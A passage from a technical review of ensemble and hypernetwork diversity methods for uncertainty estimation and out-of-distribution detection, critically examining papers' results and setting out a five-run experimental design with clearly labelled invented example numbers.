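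Too much diversity can also harm these ensembles. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) trained ensembles of eight members to classify photographs of skin lesions, and controlled their diversity through the size of the adapters' random starting weights. Uncertainty estimates improved as diversity rose, but both the estimates and accuracy got worse once the starting weights became too large.

#### Adding a diversity term

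*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds an explicit diversity term to an ensemble of adapters for reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. As training continues, the answers drift away from the reward model's training data, and some get high scores they do not deserve. Zhai and colleagues subtract the ensemble's disagreement from the score to discourage such answers.

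The diversity term stacks the A matrices of all members into one matrix and rewards a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0), and 1.41 if they are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The term therefore favours members that respond to different directions of the input.

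The term ignores B, which starts at zero. While B is zero, every member produces the same output as the pretrained model, whatever its A contains. The term also has little room to increase diversity, because random rows in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular. With five members of rank 8 and 4,096 inputs, the ratio starts within 1% of its maximum, so the term can do little except stop the rows from aligning later.

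The gains were small. For reward models based on Llama2-7B, the term raised the accuracy of a five-member LoRA ensemble from 71.0% to 72.0% and lowered ECE from 0.496 to 0.485. With the smaller OPT-330M, accuracy stayed at 69.7% and ECE rose from 0.480 to 0.481. These ECE values are hard to interpret because, by the usual definition, a model with 70% accuracy that assigned 50% confidence to every prediction would have an ECE of only 0.2.

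The evidence for OOD detection is a single plot, not an AUROC. With the diversity term, disagreement rose steadily during the language model's training, but without it, disagreement rose quickly early on and then no longer separated good answers from over-optimised ones. Subtracting the disagreement prevented over-optimisation in the summarisation experiment. But the comparison with ordinary training changed both the reward model and the scoring rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

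#### Letting adapters specialise

Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, change the loss instead of adding a penalty. With M adapters, the loss for one example is

$$\ell_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}p_m(y\mid x)^\alpha\right)$$

As α approaches 0, this loss becomes the average of the members' losses, and at α = 1 it is the loss of the averaged prediction. α therefore plays a similar role to β in the earlier discussion of joint training, but it also controls how much each adapter learns from an example. If two adapters assign the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the weaker one gets about 1% of the training signal at α = 1, which is the starvation that Lin and colleagues described. Its share rises to about 10% at α = 0.5 and approaches one half as α approaches 0.

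Intermediate values let each adapter specialise in the examples it already explains well without cutting the others off completely. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues show mathematically that spreading the adapters out can be favourable when no single set of weights fits the data, and they interpret the resulting disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. However, if the disagreement comes from people who gave contradictory answers to the same question, more data of the same kind would not remove it, so it would be better described as aleatoric uncertainty.

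Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried a penalty based on negative correlation learning. It increased disagreement at every model size, but the individual models got worse, which cancelled most of the extra benefit of averaging them, so they call the penalty pointless. They were judging how well the ensemble predicts text, however, and the penalty could still help to detect unfamiliar inputs.

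## Training a hypernetwork that does not collapse

A hypernetwork generates all its members from one set of trained weights, so they share more than members that are separate output heads or adapters. No member has its own starting weights or training run. Any difference between members therefore has to come from the noise input, and the ordinary training loss does not reward the hypernetwork for using it.

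### From a noise vector to a network

The simplest hypernetwork is a standard network that takes a noise vector as input and has one output for every weight of the target network. Its output layer quickly becomes too large as the target grows. If the target has 1 million weights and the hypernetwork's last hidden layer has 256 units, the output layer needs 256 million weights, because it connects every hidden unit to every output. At four bytes per weight, that layer takes up about a gigabyte to generate a 4-megabyte network.

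Ratzlaff and Li (2019), in *HyperGAN*, split the work into stages, and Smerkous and colleagues later used the same design:

1. Draw a latent vector z of random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. A first network turns z into several short vectors called layer codes, one for each layer of the target network.
3. A small generator for each layer turns that layer's code into its weights.
4. The target network processes a batch of images with these weights. The gradient of the loss then flows back through the weights to the generators and the first network, which are the only parts that training changes.

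For handwritten digits, HyperGAN draws 256 random numbers and turns them into three codes of 128 numbers each. From these it generates a network with about 31,500 weights.

Splitting the generator by layer saves memory only if the separate generators have smaller hidden layers. With 64 hidden units each instead of 256, they need 64 million output weights to generate a target network with 1 million weights. Smerkous and colleagues save much more in convolutional networks by giving every filter its own code and using one generator for all the filters in a layer. For a layer with 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights each, generating the whole layer at once from 256 hidden units takes 151 million output weights, but generating one filter at a time takes only 590,000. The first network must also produce 256 codes, which adds about 2 million weights if each code has 32 numbers.

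All the codes come from the same latent vector because the layers have to fit together. If the first layer outputs an ear feature and then a grass feature, but the second layer's weights treat them as grass and then ear, the network fails even though each layer would work with a compatible one. When Ratzlaff and Li gave each layer's generator its own independent noise, accuracy was about the same but the generated weights varied much less. This makes sense, since every version of a layer then has to work with every version of the others.

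### Why the generator can ignore its noise

With the ordinary loss, training minimises the average loss of the generated networks:

$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\ell(h(z))\bigr]$$

Minimising the average loss of the networks a hypernetwork generates does not encourage diversity, because an average is never lower than its smallest value. If the hypernetwork generates two networks equally often, with losses of 0.20 and 0.30, the average is 0.25, and generating only the better one would lower it to 0.20. If both networks had a loss of 0.20, the average would be the same with one or both, so keeping the second would not lower it.

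Ratzlaff and Li point out that large networks have many good solutions, so training might lead a hypernetwork to map different noise vectors to different solutions. However, Smerkous and colleagues found that a plain hypernetwork collapsed even on a small regression problem, generating networks with very similar weights.

A Bayesian training objective contains a term that prevents this. Krueger, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Hypernetworks*, train the hypernetwork to maximise

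$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\bigl[\ln p(D \mid \theta) + \ln p(\theta) - \ln q(\theta)\bigr]$$

where q is the distribution of the generated weights θ and D is the training data. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second rewards weights that are plausible under the prior. The third is the entropy of the generated weights, which grows as they spread out (it is separate from the entropy of the predictions). Krueger and colleagues note that only the third term encourages spread. The other two favour ignoring the noise and always generating the single most probable network.

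Suppose the target has one weight, w, with a standard normal posterior, and the generator is w = σε, where ε is standard normal noise. The first two terms average to −σ²/2 plus a constant, which is highest at σ = 0, where the generator has collapsed. The entropy adds ln σ, and the sum, −σ²/2 + ln σ, is highest at σ = 1, the correct spread.

### Invertible generators

The difficulty with the entropy term is that computing it requires q(θ), the probability density of the generated weights. An ordinary network can map many noise vectors to the same weights, and finding the density would mean adding up over all of them. Krueger and colleagues avoid this with an invertible generator, which never maps two noise vectors to the same output. The density is then

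$$q(\theta) = q_\epsilon(\epsilon)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial h(\epsilon)}{\partial \epsilon}\right|^{-1}$$

where q_ε is the density of the noise. The determinant measures how much the generator stretches a small region of noise. If the generator squeezes the noise into a smaller region, the density rises and the entropy falls, so the objective penalises collapse directly.

In its basic form, an invertible generator needs as many noise values as it has outputs, and an architecture that keeps the determinant quick to compute. To limit the generator's size, Krueger and colleagues generate only one scaling factor per unit of the target network. They train the direction of each unit's incoming weights in the ordinary way, and all members share it. A layer with 800 inputs and 800 units has 640,000 weights but only 800 scaling factors. Members can differ in the scale of each unit's incoming weights,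 but not in their direction. On a one-dimensional regression problem, generating only the scaling factors gave about the same uncertainty as generating all the weights.

Training was still delicate. Krueger and colleagues recommend small starting weights for the hypernetwork, so that the noise has little influence at first. Normalising the weights inside the hypernetwork made training much more stable. They also had to keep the predicted probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid numerical failures.

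They trained on handwritten digits and tested on five sources of unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by low confidence in the top class.

| OOD data | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Bayesian hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.970 | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.892 |
| Omniglot characters | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.949 |
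| CIFAR-10 without colour | 0.956 | 0.987 | 0.966 |
| NotMNIST letters | 0.811 | 0.978 | 0.901 |

The hypernetwork usually did better than a single network, but it beat Monte Carlo dropout only on uniform noise. Krueger and colleagues also left out one digit at a time during training and tested whether the networks could detect it. Averaged over the ten digits, the AUROC for mutual information was 0.954 with dropout and 0.933 with the larger of two hypernetworks. A single network scored by its confidence reached 0.935, so the disagreement between generated networks gave no advantage here.

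Like repulsion between weights, the entropy term can reward different weights that compute the same function. Krueger and colleagues trained a hypernetwork for the model y = abx on data where y is roughly equal to x, and it generated weights near a = b = 1 and near a = b = −1. They correctly present this as evidence that the hypernetwork can represent several separate solutions, but both solutions compute y = x. Ensemble members drawn from both solutions would therefore disagree no more than members drawn from one.

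### An adversarial term on the layer codes

HyperGAN does not use the density, so its generator need not be invertible. Like a generative adversarial network, it is trained with a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the layer codes from random vectors drawn from a widely spread normal distribution, while the first network learns to produce codes that the discriminator cannot distinguish from those vectors. If the first network always produced the same codes, the discriminator would recognise them easily, so the adversarial term penalises collapse.

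Ratzlaff and Li applied the discriminator to the codes because they found it hard to train one on the weights, which are far more numerous and lack the regular structure of an image. The discriminator therefore does not stop the layer generators from turning varied codes into nearly the same weights.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, removing the discriminator left accuracy unchanged but reduced the variation in the weights. Even with the discriminator, the variation fell as training went on. Ratzlaff and Li suggest stopping once accuracy levels off, so the developer would have to choose the stopping point carefully.

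The HyperGAN paper concludes that HyperGAN's networks are far more diverse than independently trained ones, but its measure of diversity, how much the length of the weight vector varies between networks, does not support this. For the first layer of the digit classifiers, the standard deviation of the length was 21% of the mean with HyperGAN and 1% with independent training. However, weight vectors can differ in length without the networks computing different functions. HyperGAN's target networks use leaky ReLU activations, whose output doubles when their input doubles, so doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights changes both lengths but not the function. Independently trained networks can also have weight vectors of equal length that point in very different directions, and Fort and colleagues found that independently trained solutions were nearly orthogonal.

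The generated networks' predictions are better evidence that HyperGAN did not collapse completely. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 76.3% with one generated network to 77.5% with ten, whereas averaging identical networks would have changed nothing. Accuracy with a hundred networks was 77.7%, so generating more than ten added little. Images altered to fool one generated network fooled only 50% to 70% of the others.

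The outlier tests are mainly of historical interest. Ratzlaff and Li trained on digits and tested on NotMNIST, then trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other five. They report that HyperGAN had higher predictive entropy on the unfamiliar images than ordinary ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and two other Bayesian methods. They plot the entropy on unfamiliar images but give no AUROC. A method that is less confident about everything would also have higher entropy on these images, without being any better at telling them from familiar ones.

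### Repelling generated networks through their noise

SVGD can also train a hypernetwork. In amortised SVGD, which Dilin Wang and Qiang Liu proposed in 2016, the hypernetwork generates a set of networks, SVGD computes how each should move, and backpropagation turns these movements into an update of the hypernetwork. But SVGD computes the best movements for networks that can move independently, whereas updating the hypernetwork moves all the generated networks together.

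Ratzlaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Particle Variational Inference via Estimation of Functional Gradients*, instead compute the best direction for the generator f as a function:

$$\phi(z) = \mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[k(z', z)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p(\theta \mid D)\Big|_{\theta = f(z')} + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z'}\right)^{-1}\nabla_{z'}k(z', z)\right]$$

As in SVGD, the first part moves networks towards weights that fit the data and the second pushes them apart, but here the kernel k compares noise vectors instead of weights. The Jacobian, ∂f/∂z′, measures how much the generated weights change with the noise. When the generator starts to collapse, the weights hardly change with the noise, so the Jacobian is small, its inverse is large and the push becomes stronger. For the generator w = σε, the inverse is 1/σ, so halving the spread σ doubles the push.

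A matrix has an inverse only if it is square, so the method needs as many noise values as there are weights. Ratzlaff and colleagues keep the generator small by feeding only the first few noise values into a network g and adding the whole noise vector to its output:

$$f(z) = g(z_{1:k}) + \lambda z$$

For the image classifiers, k was less than 2% of the number of weights. Most weights also receive a noise value that g does not use, so the generated weights cannot all be identical, whatever g learns.

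Inverting the Jacobian exactly takes too much computation for a large target. Ratzlaff and colleagues first tried to approximate the result with an iterative solver, alternating it with the generator's updates. This did not converge even for Bayesian linear regression, because each update needs new random noise, so the problem changed at every step. They replaced the solver with a helper network that learns to predict the inverse Jacobian multiplied by the kernel's gradient. Compared with amortised SVGD, the helper increased training time by 28% on digits and 78% on CIFAR-10. The increase was larger on CIFAR-10 because the helper outputs one number for every weight of the target, and the CIFAR-10 target has more weights.

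In a linear regression with three weights, where the posterior is known exactly, the helper came close to matching the exact inverse. The error in the weights' covariance was 0.128 with the helper, 0.106 with the exact inverse, 0.158 with amortised SVGD and 1.0 with a plain ensemble. The ensemble collapsed because this regression has only one best solution, which all the members reached despite their different starting weights.

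Ratzlaff and colleagues trained image classifiers on six classes and used the other four as OOD data. Each method used ten networks. The table lists their method as "generative inference".

| Method | MNIST, AUROC | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.972 | 0.652 | 73.5% | 0.033 |
| SVGD without a hypernetwork | 0.989 | 0.683 | 80.3% | 0.055 |
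| Amortised SVGD | 0.958 | 0.636 | 71.1% | 0.073 |
| Generative inference | 0.988 | 0.677 | 76.2% | 0.018 |

The new method detected unfamiliar classes better than amortised SVGD and the plain ensemble, and almost as well as SVGD. On CIFAR-10, however, the four methods rank in the same order by AUROC as by accuracy, so better classification may explain part of the gain in detection. The experiments also used small convolutional target networks, without the residual connections or batch normalisation of standard image classifiers.

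### HE-CKA on generated networks

Smerkous and colleagues apply HE-CKA, their penalty on similar features, to a hypernetwork in almost the same way as to an ordinary ensemble. At each step they draw several noise vectors, generate a network from each, pass the same batch through all the networks and add the penalty to their average loss. The gradient updates the hypernetwork instead of the individual members. The method needs no density, discriminator or inverse Jacobian, but it must run several generated networks at every training step, whereas Krueger and colleagues used only one per batch.

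The remedies act at different points between the noise and the prediction, so each can fail in a different way.

| Remedy | What it spreads out | What it needs | How members can still agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy term | Weights or scaling factors | An invertible generator | Different weights compute the same function |
| Discriminator | Layer codes | A second network to train against | The layer generators ignore differences in the codes |
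| Functional gradient | Weights | Noise for every weight and a helper network | Different weights compute the same function |
| HE-CKA | Features on the current batch | Several generated networks at every step | Later layers ignore differences in the features |

The small regression problem gives the most direct evidence that HE-CKA reduces collapse. Its training data included only two points in the middle of the curve, where the predictions should have been uncertain. The plain hypernetwork's members made predictions that agreed there, and adding HE-CKA made them differ. Smerkous and colleagues also show a hypernetwork separating four clusters of points with suitable uncertainty around them, but they trained it with added outliers and a term that raises the entropy of predictions on those outliers.

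Every image experiment with a HE-CKA hypernetwork uses the same two additions. The next table shows results for small networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, with FashionMNIST as OOD data. "Full method" means HE-CKA with synthetic outliers and the entropy term.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 82.3% | 0.029 | 0.659 | 0.500 |
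| Plain hypernetwork | 81.2% | 0.043 | 0.464 | 0.649 |
| Hypernetwork, full method | 82.4% | 0.031 | 0.981 | 0.775 |
| Plain ensemble | 83.9% | 0.013 | 0.861 | 0.961 |
| Ensemble, full method | 84.1% | 0.017 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The plain hypernetwork's AUROC for entropy was worse than chance and worse than a single network's. Its AUROC for mutual information was above 0.5, so some informative disagreement remained among the networks it generated.

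The full method raised the AUROC for entropy by 0.517, but for mutual information by only 0.127. The mutual information results also varied widely between the five runs, with a reported error of 0.095. Most of the improvement therefore came from individual members becoming unsure about clothing, which the entropy term trains them to do. Disagreement between members was still far more informative in a plain ensemble, with no penalty and no outliers, than in the improved hypernetwork.

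The entropy term can discourage disagreement, but it did not prevent disagreement in the fixed ensemble, which was trained with the same terms and reached 0.997 using mutual information. Similar features do not explain the hypernetwork's weak disagreement either. Smerkous and colleagues report that their penalties reduced feature similarity especially strongly in the hypernetwork tests. The generated networks seem to have acquired different features without disagreeing much more usefully about unfamiliar images.

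On CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data, the hypernetwork's disagreement was more useful. The full method reached an AUROC of 0.881 by entropy and 0.888 by mutual information. The matching fixed ensemble still scored higher, at 0.965 and 0.966, and was more accurate (86.1% compared with 83.6%). The hypernetwork was better calibrated on CIFAR-10, with an ECE of 0.011 compared with 0.054, but the ensemble was better calibrated on Dirty-MNIST.

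Differences in training complicate the comparison. Smerkous and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 hypernetwork difficult to train, so they trained it for 180 epochs instead of 143. They also used group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each image, to keep the size of its features stable. Either change could have affected calibration. On Dirty-MNIST, they trained the hypernetworks for 85 epochs instead of 50, at a lower learning rate.

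Two missing comparisons matter more. Smerkous and colleagues did not report results for a plain hypernetwork on CIFAR-10, so it is unknown whether one would have collapsed there or how much the full method improved on it. They also did not test HE-CKA without outliers when training a hypernetwork on images. The image results therefore show that combining HE-CKA with outliers works much better than a plain hypernetwork on Dirty-MNIST, but not how much HE-CKA contributed.

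### A hypernetwork without a diversity term

Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, rely on the noise alone. Their system, HyperDM, uses a hypernetwork to generate the weights of a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. HyperDM generates M diffusion models and runs each N times on the same input, which gives N different plausible images per model. The variance within each model's predictions, averaged over the models, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The variance between the models' average predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty.

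The training loss is the ordinary one for a diffusion model, the squared error in predicting the noise added to a training image. It contains neither a diversity penalty nor the entropy term that Krueger and colleagues used. Chan and colleagues write that the generated weights do not collapse because many different weights give plausible predictions. But as the example with two equally good networks shows, this only means that variety neither raises nor lowers the loss.

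Their simplest experiment suggests that the members do agree too much. They trained HyperDM to predict a sine wave from noisy examples with a noise variance of 0.01. Estimating even one constant from n such examples leaves a variance of 0.01/n, and a sine wave takes more than one number to describe, so the epistemic variance should be larger than 0.01/n unless one already knows a lot about the curve.

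| Training examples | HyperDM's epistemic variance (millionths) | Variance for one constant (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 192 | 100 |
| 200 | 22 | 50 |
| 400 | 12 | 25 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 12.5 |

HyperDM's estimate falls as the data increase, as it should, but it is below this minimum in three of the four cases. With 800 examples, much of the estimate may be sampling noise rather than disagreement between models, because each model's average comes from 10,000 random predictions. Even if all the models were identical, these averages would have a variance of about 0.01/10,000, or one millionth.

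The result with 100 examples is also worrying, because HyperDM's average prediction was poor, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 8.5 decibels. For a wave with a peak of 1, this corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.14. That error is roughly 700 times the epistemic variance, so the models made nearly the same inaccurate predictions.

Even when generated models disagree too little overall, their disagreement can still be largest at the anomalous parts of an input. Chan and colleagues trained HyperDM to reconstruct CT scans and to forecast temperatures, then added metal implants to a scan and a hot spot in Canada to a weather map. Epistemic uncertainty was high at both additions, and the hot spot stood out more clearly than with an ensemble of ten separately trained diffusion models. With four or fewer generated models, the hot spot stood out less and uncertainty elsewhere was too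 high. On the CT data, HyperDM took 49 minutes to train, compared with 441 for the ensemble, and the reconstructions were about equally good. Each test used one altered image and no detection score, so it is unclear how often HyperDM would detect such anomalies or raise false alarms.

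## Testing whether diversity caused the improvement

Smerkous and colleagues improved outlier detection by combining HE-CKA, which pushes ensemble members apart, with synthetic outliers and an entropy term. Their results do not include a run with only the synthetic outliers and the entropy term, so it is unclear how much HE-CKA contributed. Other claims about diversity have the same weakness, because methods that push members apart often change something else. Five training runs can separate the most common causes of improvement.

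### Five training runs

All five runs train ensembles of the same size and architecture on the same labelled images, and differ only in what they add to the members' ordinary loss.

| Run | Addition to the loss | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | – | – |
| Training penalty | Diversity penalty on training images | Plain | Repulsion without any outliers |
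| Entropy term | Reward for high entropy on outliers | Plain | Outlier exposure without repulsion |
| Outlier penalty | Diversity penalty on outliers | Plain | Repulsion on outliers without the entropy term |
| Both | Entropy term and diversity penalty on outliers | Entropy term | Repulsion on top of outlier exposure |

The comparison in the bottom row matters most for a method like HE-CKA with outliers. Both ensembles train on the same outliers and learn to give uncertain predictions on them, so they differ only in the repulsion.

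The plain run should also process the outliers, even though its loss excludes them. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average and spread over a batch, so including noise images in the batch can change what a network learns.

A gain from repulsion does not prove that disagreement produced it, because a penalty can also change how uncertain each member is on its own. One check is to score the images with the entropy of a single member. If one member of the penalised ensemble beats one member of the plain ensemble by as much as the full ensembles differ, the gain came from the individual members. Another check is to reverse the sign of the penalty, as Abe and colleagues did on training images. If pulling members together helps as much as pushing them apart, diversity did not cause the gain.

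The test should also compare runs with equal compute. HE-CKA roughly doubled the time per batch for five ResNet-18s, so a plain ensemble could use the same compute to train for about twice as many steps or to have more members. A thorough test reports both this comparison, which shows whether the penalty is worth the extra compute, and one with equal numbers of members and steps, which isolates the penalty's effect.

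Tuning the diversity penalty more than the baseline can produce an apparent gain even if the penalty has no effect. Suppose that random variation between settings has a standard deviation of 0.01 in AUROC and that no setting has any real effect. The best of twenty settings will then score about 0.019 above average. If someone tries twenty settings for the penalty and one for the plain ensemble, and reports the AUROC on the same images used to choose the setting, the penalty will appear to add about 0.019.

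Finally, each setup needs to be trained with several random seeds, and setups trained with the same seed should share their starting weights and data order. Comparing two setups seed by seed then removes much of the variation that affects both. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues did this with ten seeds in their study of output heads, and called a difference significant if its average was at least 2.26 times its standard error.

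With five members per ensemble and ten seeds, the full design requires training 250 networks. Training output heads on a frozen network takes far less compute, but the seeds then vary only the heads.

### An invented set of results

The numbers in this table are invented. They are AUROCs for ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten seeds, with CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data and SVHN as far-OOD data. We assume that every difference between two runs has a standard error of 0.004.

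| Run | Far, entropy | Far, mutual information | Near, entropy | Near, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.860 |
| Training penalty | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.876 | 0.855 |
| Entropy term | 0.985 | 0.930 | 0.890 | 0.862 |
| Outlier penalty | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.885 | 0.875 |
| Both | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.892 | 0.874 |

With entropy as the score, far-OOD AUROC rises by 0.057 from the first row to the last. The entropy term alone gives 0.055 of that. Repulsion adds the remaining 0.002, which is half a standard error and could easily be chance. A paper that reported only those two rows could claim that its diverse ensemble produced the whole gain.

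With mutual information as the score, adding repulsion to the plain ensemble raises the far-OOD AUROC by 0.060. Adding it to an ensemble that already has the entropy term raises the AUROC by 0.035, almost nine standard errors. The second gain is smaller because the benefits overlap. The entropy term alone adds 0.030, but the two together add only 0.065. Repulsion's share of the total gain therefore depends on the comparison, and researchers should state which one they used.

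Repulsion made the members' disagreement more informative but hardly improved the best detector. With entropy as the score, the run without repulsion reaches 0.985 on far-OOD images and 0.890 on near-OOD images, while the best results with repulsion are 0.987 and 0.892. Repulsion on outputs had a similar split on CIFAR-10, where it improved disagreement as a score but made entropy worse. Someone who only wants to detect outliers could therefore leave the penalty out. It might still be useful for separating unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous familiar ones, because entropy is high for both and a more informative disagreement score could help tell them apart.

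If no outliers are available for training, only the first two rows matter. They differ by at most 0.005, little more than one standard error, so these results give no reason to use the penalty on training images.

### Test data that can reverse the verdict

Averages over many test sets can hide a loss on the harder ones. Suppose a benchmark has four far-OOD sets and two near-OOD sets, and a diversity penalty raises AUROC by 0.03 on each far-OOD set but lowers it by 0.03 on each near-OOD set. The average rises by 0.01, even though the method has become worse at near-OOD detection, which is already difficult for plain ensembles. Reporting near-OOD and far-OOD results separately avoids this problem.

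Test outliers can also be too similar to the training outliers. Testing on new images from the same source is not enough, because when Steger and colleagues repelled heads on images of house numbers, the heads got better only at detecting house numbers. With several sources, one can train with each in turn and average the results over only the sources not used in that run.

A sound test uses one source of outliers for training, a second for choosing the penalty strength and the uncertainty score, and a third for the final result. If no second source is available, one can follow Jain and colleagues' advice and choose the strongest penalty that does not increase the loss on held-out familiar data. This may miss the best setting for detection, but it avoids tuning the method to the test outliers.

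Calibration results depend on whether the images are familiar or shifted. In this second invented example, a diversity penalty makes an ensemble less confident on both ordinary and corrupted images.

| Images | Accuracy of both ensembles | Confidence, plain | Confidence, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| Corrupted | 75% | 88% | 78% |

If all predictions in a row fall into one bin, the plain ensemble has an ECE of 0.01 on ordinary images and 0.13 on corrupted ones, while the diverse ensemble has 0.05 and 0.03. Which ensemble looks better calibrated therefore depends on which row a paper reports.

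Temperature scaling, a simple correction, might achieve the same thing as the penalty. It divides a classifier's raw class scores by a constant, making all its predictions more or less confident without changing the most likely class. Researchers usually choose the constant using held-out familiar images. In the example, scaling would raise the diverse ensemble's confidence on both ordinary and corrupted images, so the ensemble would lose some of its advantage on the corrupted ones. A calibration comparison should therefore include results with temperature scaling applied to every ensemble.

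ECE also needs a companion measure, because a useless classifier can be perfectly calibrated. If half the images show cats and half show dogs, a classifier that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 for every image has an ECE of zero. Haußmann and colleagues recommend adding a score that also rewards informative predictions, such as the Brier score. For two classes, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

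where p_i is the predicted probability of class 1 and y_i is 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. The useless classifier scores 0.25, while a perfect one scores 0. The Brier score also has no bins, and in their experiments it varied less between seeds than ECE, relative to its size.

### One larger network

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one of its members, so part of its advantage may come from size. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, compared ensembles with single larger networks. In one comparison, the predictions of an ensemble of four ResNet-18s correlated strongly, image by image, with those of one ResNet-18 four times as wide, on both familiar and OOD data (summarised in Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024, *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*).

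A single network four times as wide as a ResNet-18 has about sixteen times as many weights, because each weight matrix grows with the width of the layers on both sides of it. The ensemble has only four times as many weights as one ResNet-18, so the comparison is generous to the single network. Doubling the width instead would bring the two weight counts closer together.

Dern and colleagues explain why an ensemble and a single larger model can be so similar. They study random feature models, which resemble networks with one hidden layer of random, frozen units and a trainable output layer. If the model has more hidden units than training examples, it can fit the examples exactly. They prove that, under mild conditions, averaging infinitely many such models gives the same prediction as one model with infinitely many units. With a small penalty on large weights, the two predictions differ by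 at most a constant times the strength of the penalty.

A similar argument applies to finite networks. Suppose the predictions of a model with 1,000 random units vary around the infinite-width prediction with a variance of 0.08. Averaging four independent models of this size reduces the variance to 0.02. One model with 4,000 units also has a variance of about 0.02, because the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of units. In an experiment on Californian house prices, Dern and colleagues found that ensembles of ordinary neural networks had about the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

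The theory covers ensembles whose members train independently, so it does not predict how an ensemble trained with a diversity penalty would compare with one larger network. It also concerns prediction error rather than outlier detection, where a single network has no disagreement between members to use as a score. But if a penalty improves accuracy on shifted data, that is little reason to choose the ensemble unless it also beats one larger network with the same compute.

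The same proof shows that the average of many members equals the infinite-width prediction, so the variance between members at an input equals the average squared change in a member's prediction if that member were made infinitely wide. Disagreement therefore measures sensitivity to model size, which may or may not be high where data are missing.

In one special case, the two coincide. If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance at an input x is

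$$\text{variance}(x) = v(x)\,\frac{c}{D - N - 1}$$

Here D is the number of units and N is the number of training examples. The constant c depends on the training data but not on x, and v(x) is the uncertainty that a Gaussian process would have at x. In this case, disagreement does show how well the data determine the prediction. But features from ReLU units are not Gaussian, and in a small experiment with six training points and 200 ReLU units, the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's uncertainty.

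### Detectors that need one trained network

A single network can provide more information than its confidence in the top class. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues list several detectors that work on a trained network without changing it.

| Detector | When it treats an image as unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The top class has a low probability |
| Energy | The raw class scores are low overall |
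| Mahalanobis distance | The features are far from the average of every class, allowing for their usual spread |
| Nearest neighbours | The features are far from those of similar training images |
| ViM | The features point outside the main directions of the training data, relative to the class scores |

These detectors use information that the final probabilities discard. For example, raw scores of (10, 0) and (3, −7) give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The energy detector computes the logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials, which is about 10 for the first pair and 3 for the second, so it can distinguish the two pairs, while an ensemble that compares only probabilities cannot.

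Gillis, Spadon and colleagues took one of their networks, a ResNet-18, from OpenOOD, a public benchmark that compares outlier detectors on common networks and datasets. On this network, the nearest-neighbour detector beat their best ensemble of heads. Using the same network matters because AUROC depends heavily on the features, and they caution against comparing their AUROCs across experiments whose networks differ in depth.

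A distance detector can also use the full ensemble, by computing a distance for each member and averaging the results. If this average detects out-of-distribution inputs better than the members' disagreement does, the ensemble may be useful even if its diversity penalty is not. A more direct test is to combine the distance score with mutual information, which measures this disagreement, and check whether the AUROC rises. If it doesn't, the disagreement adds no useful information to the distances.

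### Disagreement in wider networks

The members of a plain ensemble may disagree less as they get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and first demonstrates it with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles.

Suppose two networks give a pair of classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and two others give (0.1, 0.9). The mutual information among the four is 0.368 nats. If the networks are split into two groups, each containing one network of each kind, both groups have an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5). The mutual information between the groups is then zero, and all the disagreement is within them. In general, the total mutual information is the part between groups plus the average part within them, and the part between groups disappears as the groups become large.

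Kirsch trained 24 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on SVHN fell and detection slowly got worse. Part of the drop in mutual information may have occurred because larger groups also meant fewer groups, which lowers the maximum possible value. With two groups, mutual information cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. In a smaller regression experiment, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten, and disagreement still fell as the groups grew.

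He suggests that a wide network behaves like such a group, because each layer adds up the contributions of many units. To look for the effect, he trained ensembles of ten simple networks on MNIST at different widths and tested them on FashionMNIST. The gap in the table is the average mutual information on FashionMNIST minus the average on MNIST.

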